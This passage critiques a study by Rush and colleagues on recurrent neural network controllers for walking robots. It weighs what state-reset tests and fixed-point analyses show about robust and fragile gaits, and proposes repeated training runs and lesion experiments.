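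When the researchers set the recurrent states to zero, fragile robots continued to walk, which suggested to them that these robots relied more on their senses and less on recurrence. A single reset is not conclusive, since the two-neuron oscillator would also resume its rhythm from a state of zero. Keeping the recurrent state at zero would be a stricter test, because a robot that still walked would not need its memory to do so.

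By the five tests, the study describes recovery from pushes well and shows how certain disturbances alter the gait. It doesn't trace walking or recovery to particular cells and connections, and the fixed points have not yet led to a successful prediction about a new situation. Rush and colleagues suggest that the robust network may encode accelerations that its sensors do not measure, but say that this needs further analysis. The comparison with other solutions is also limited to one robust and one fragile controller, so the difference between three and seven fixed points could result from chance in training.

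Repeated training runs would settle that last point. To find which cells produce the walking, the analyst could first choose a small group of cells using lesion methods, which already work on far larger networks. The analyst could then predict how the gait will change if a particular connection between those cells fails at a particular moment in the step, and test the prediction by cutting that connection at that moment.
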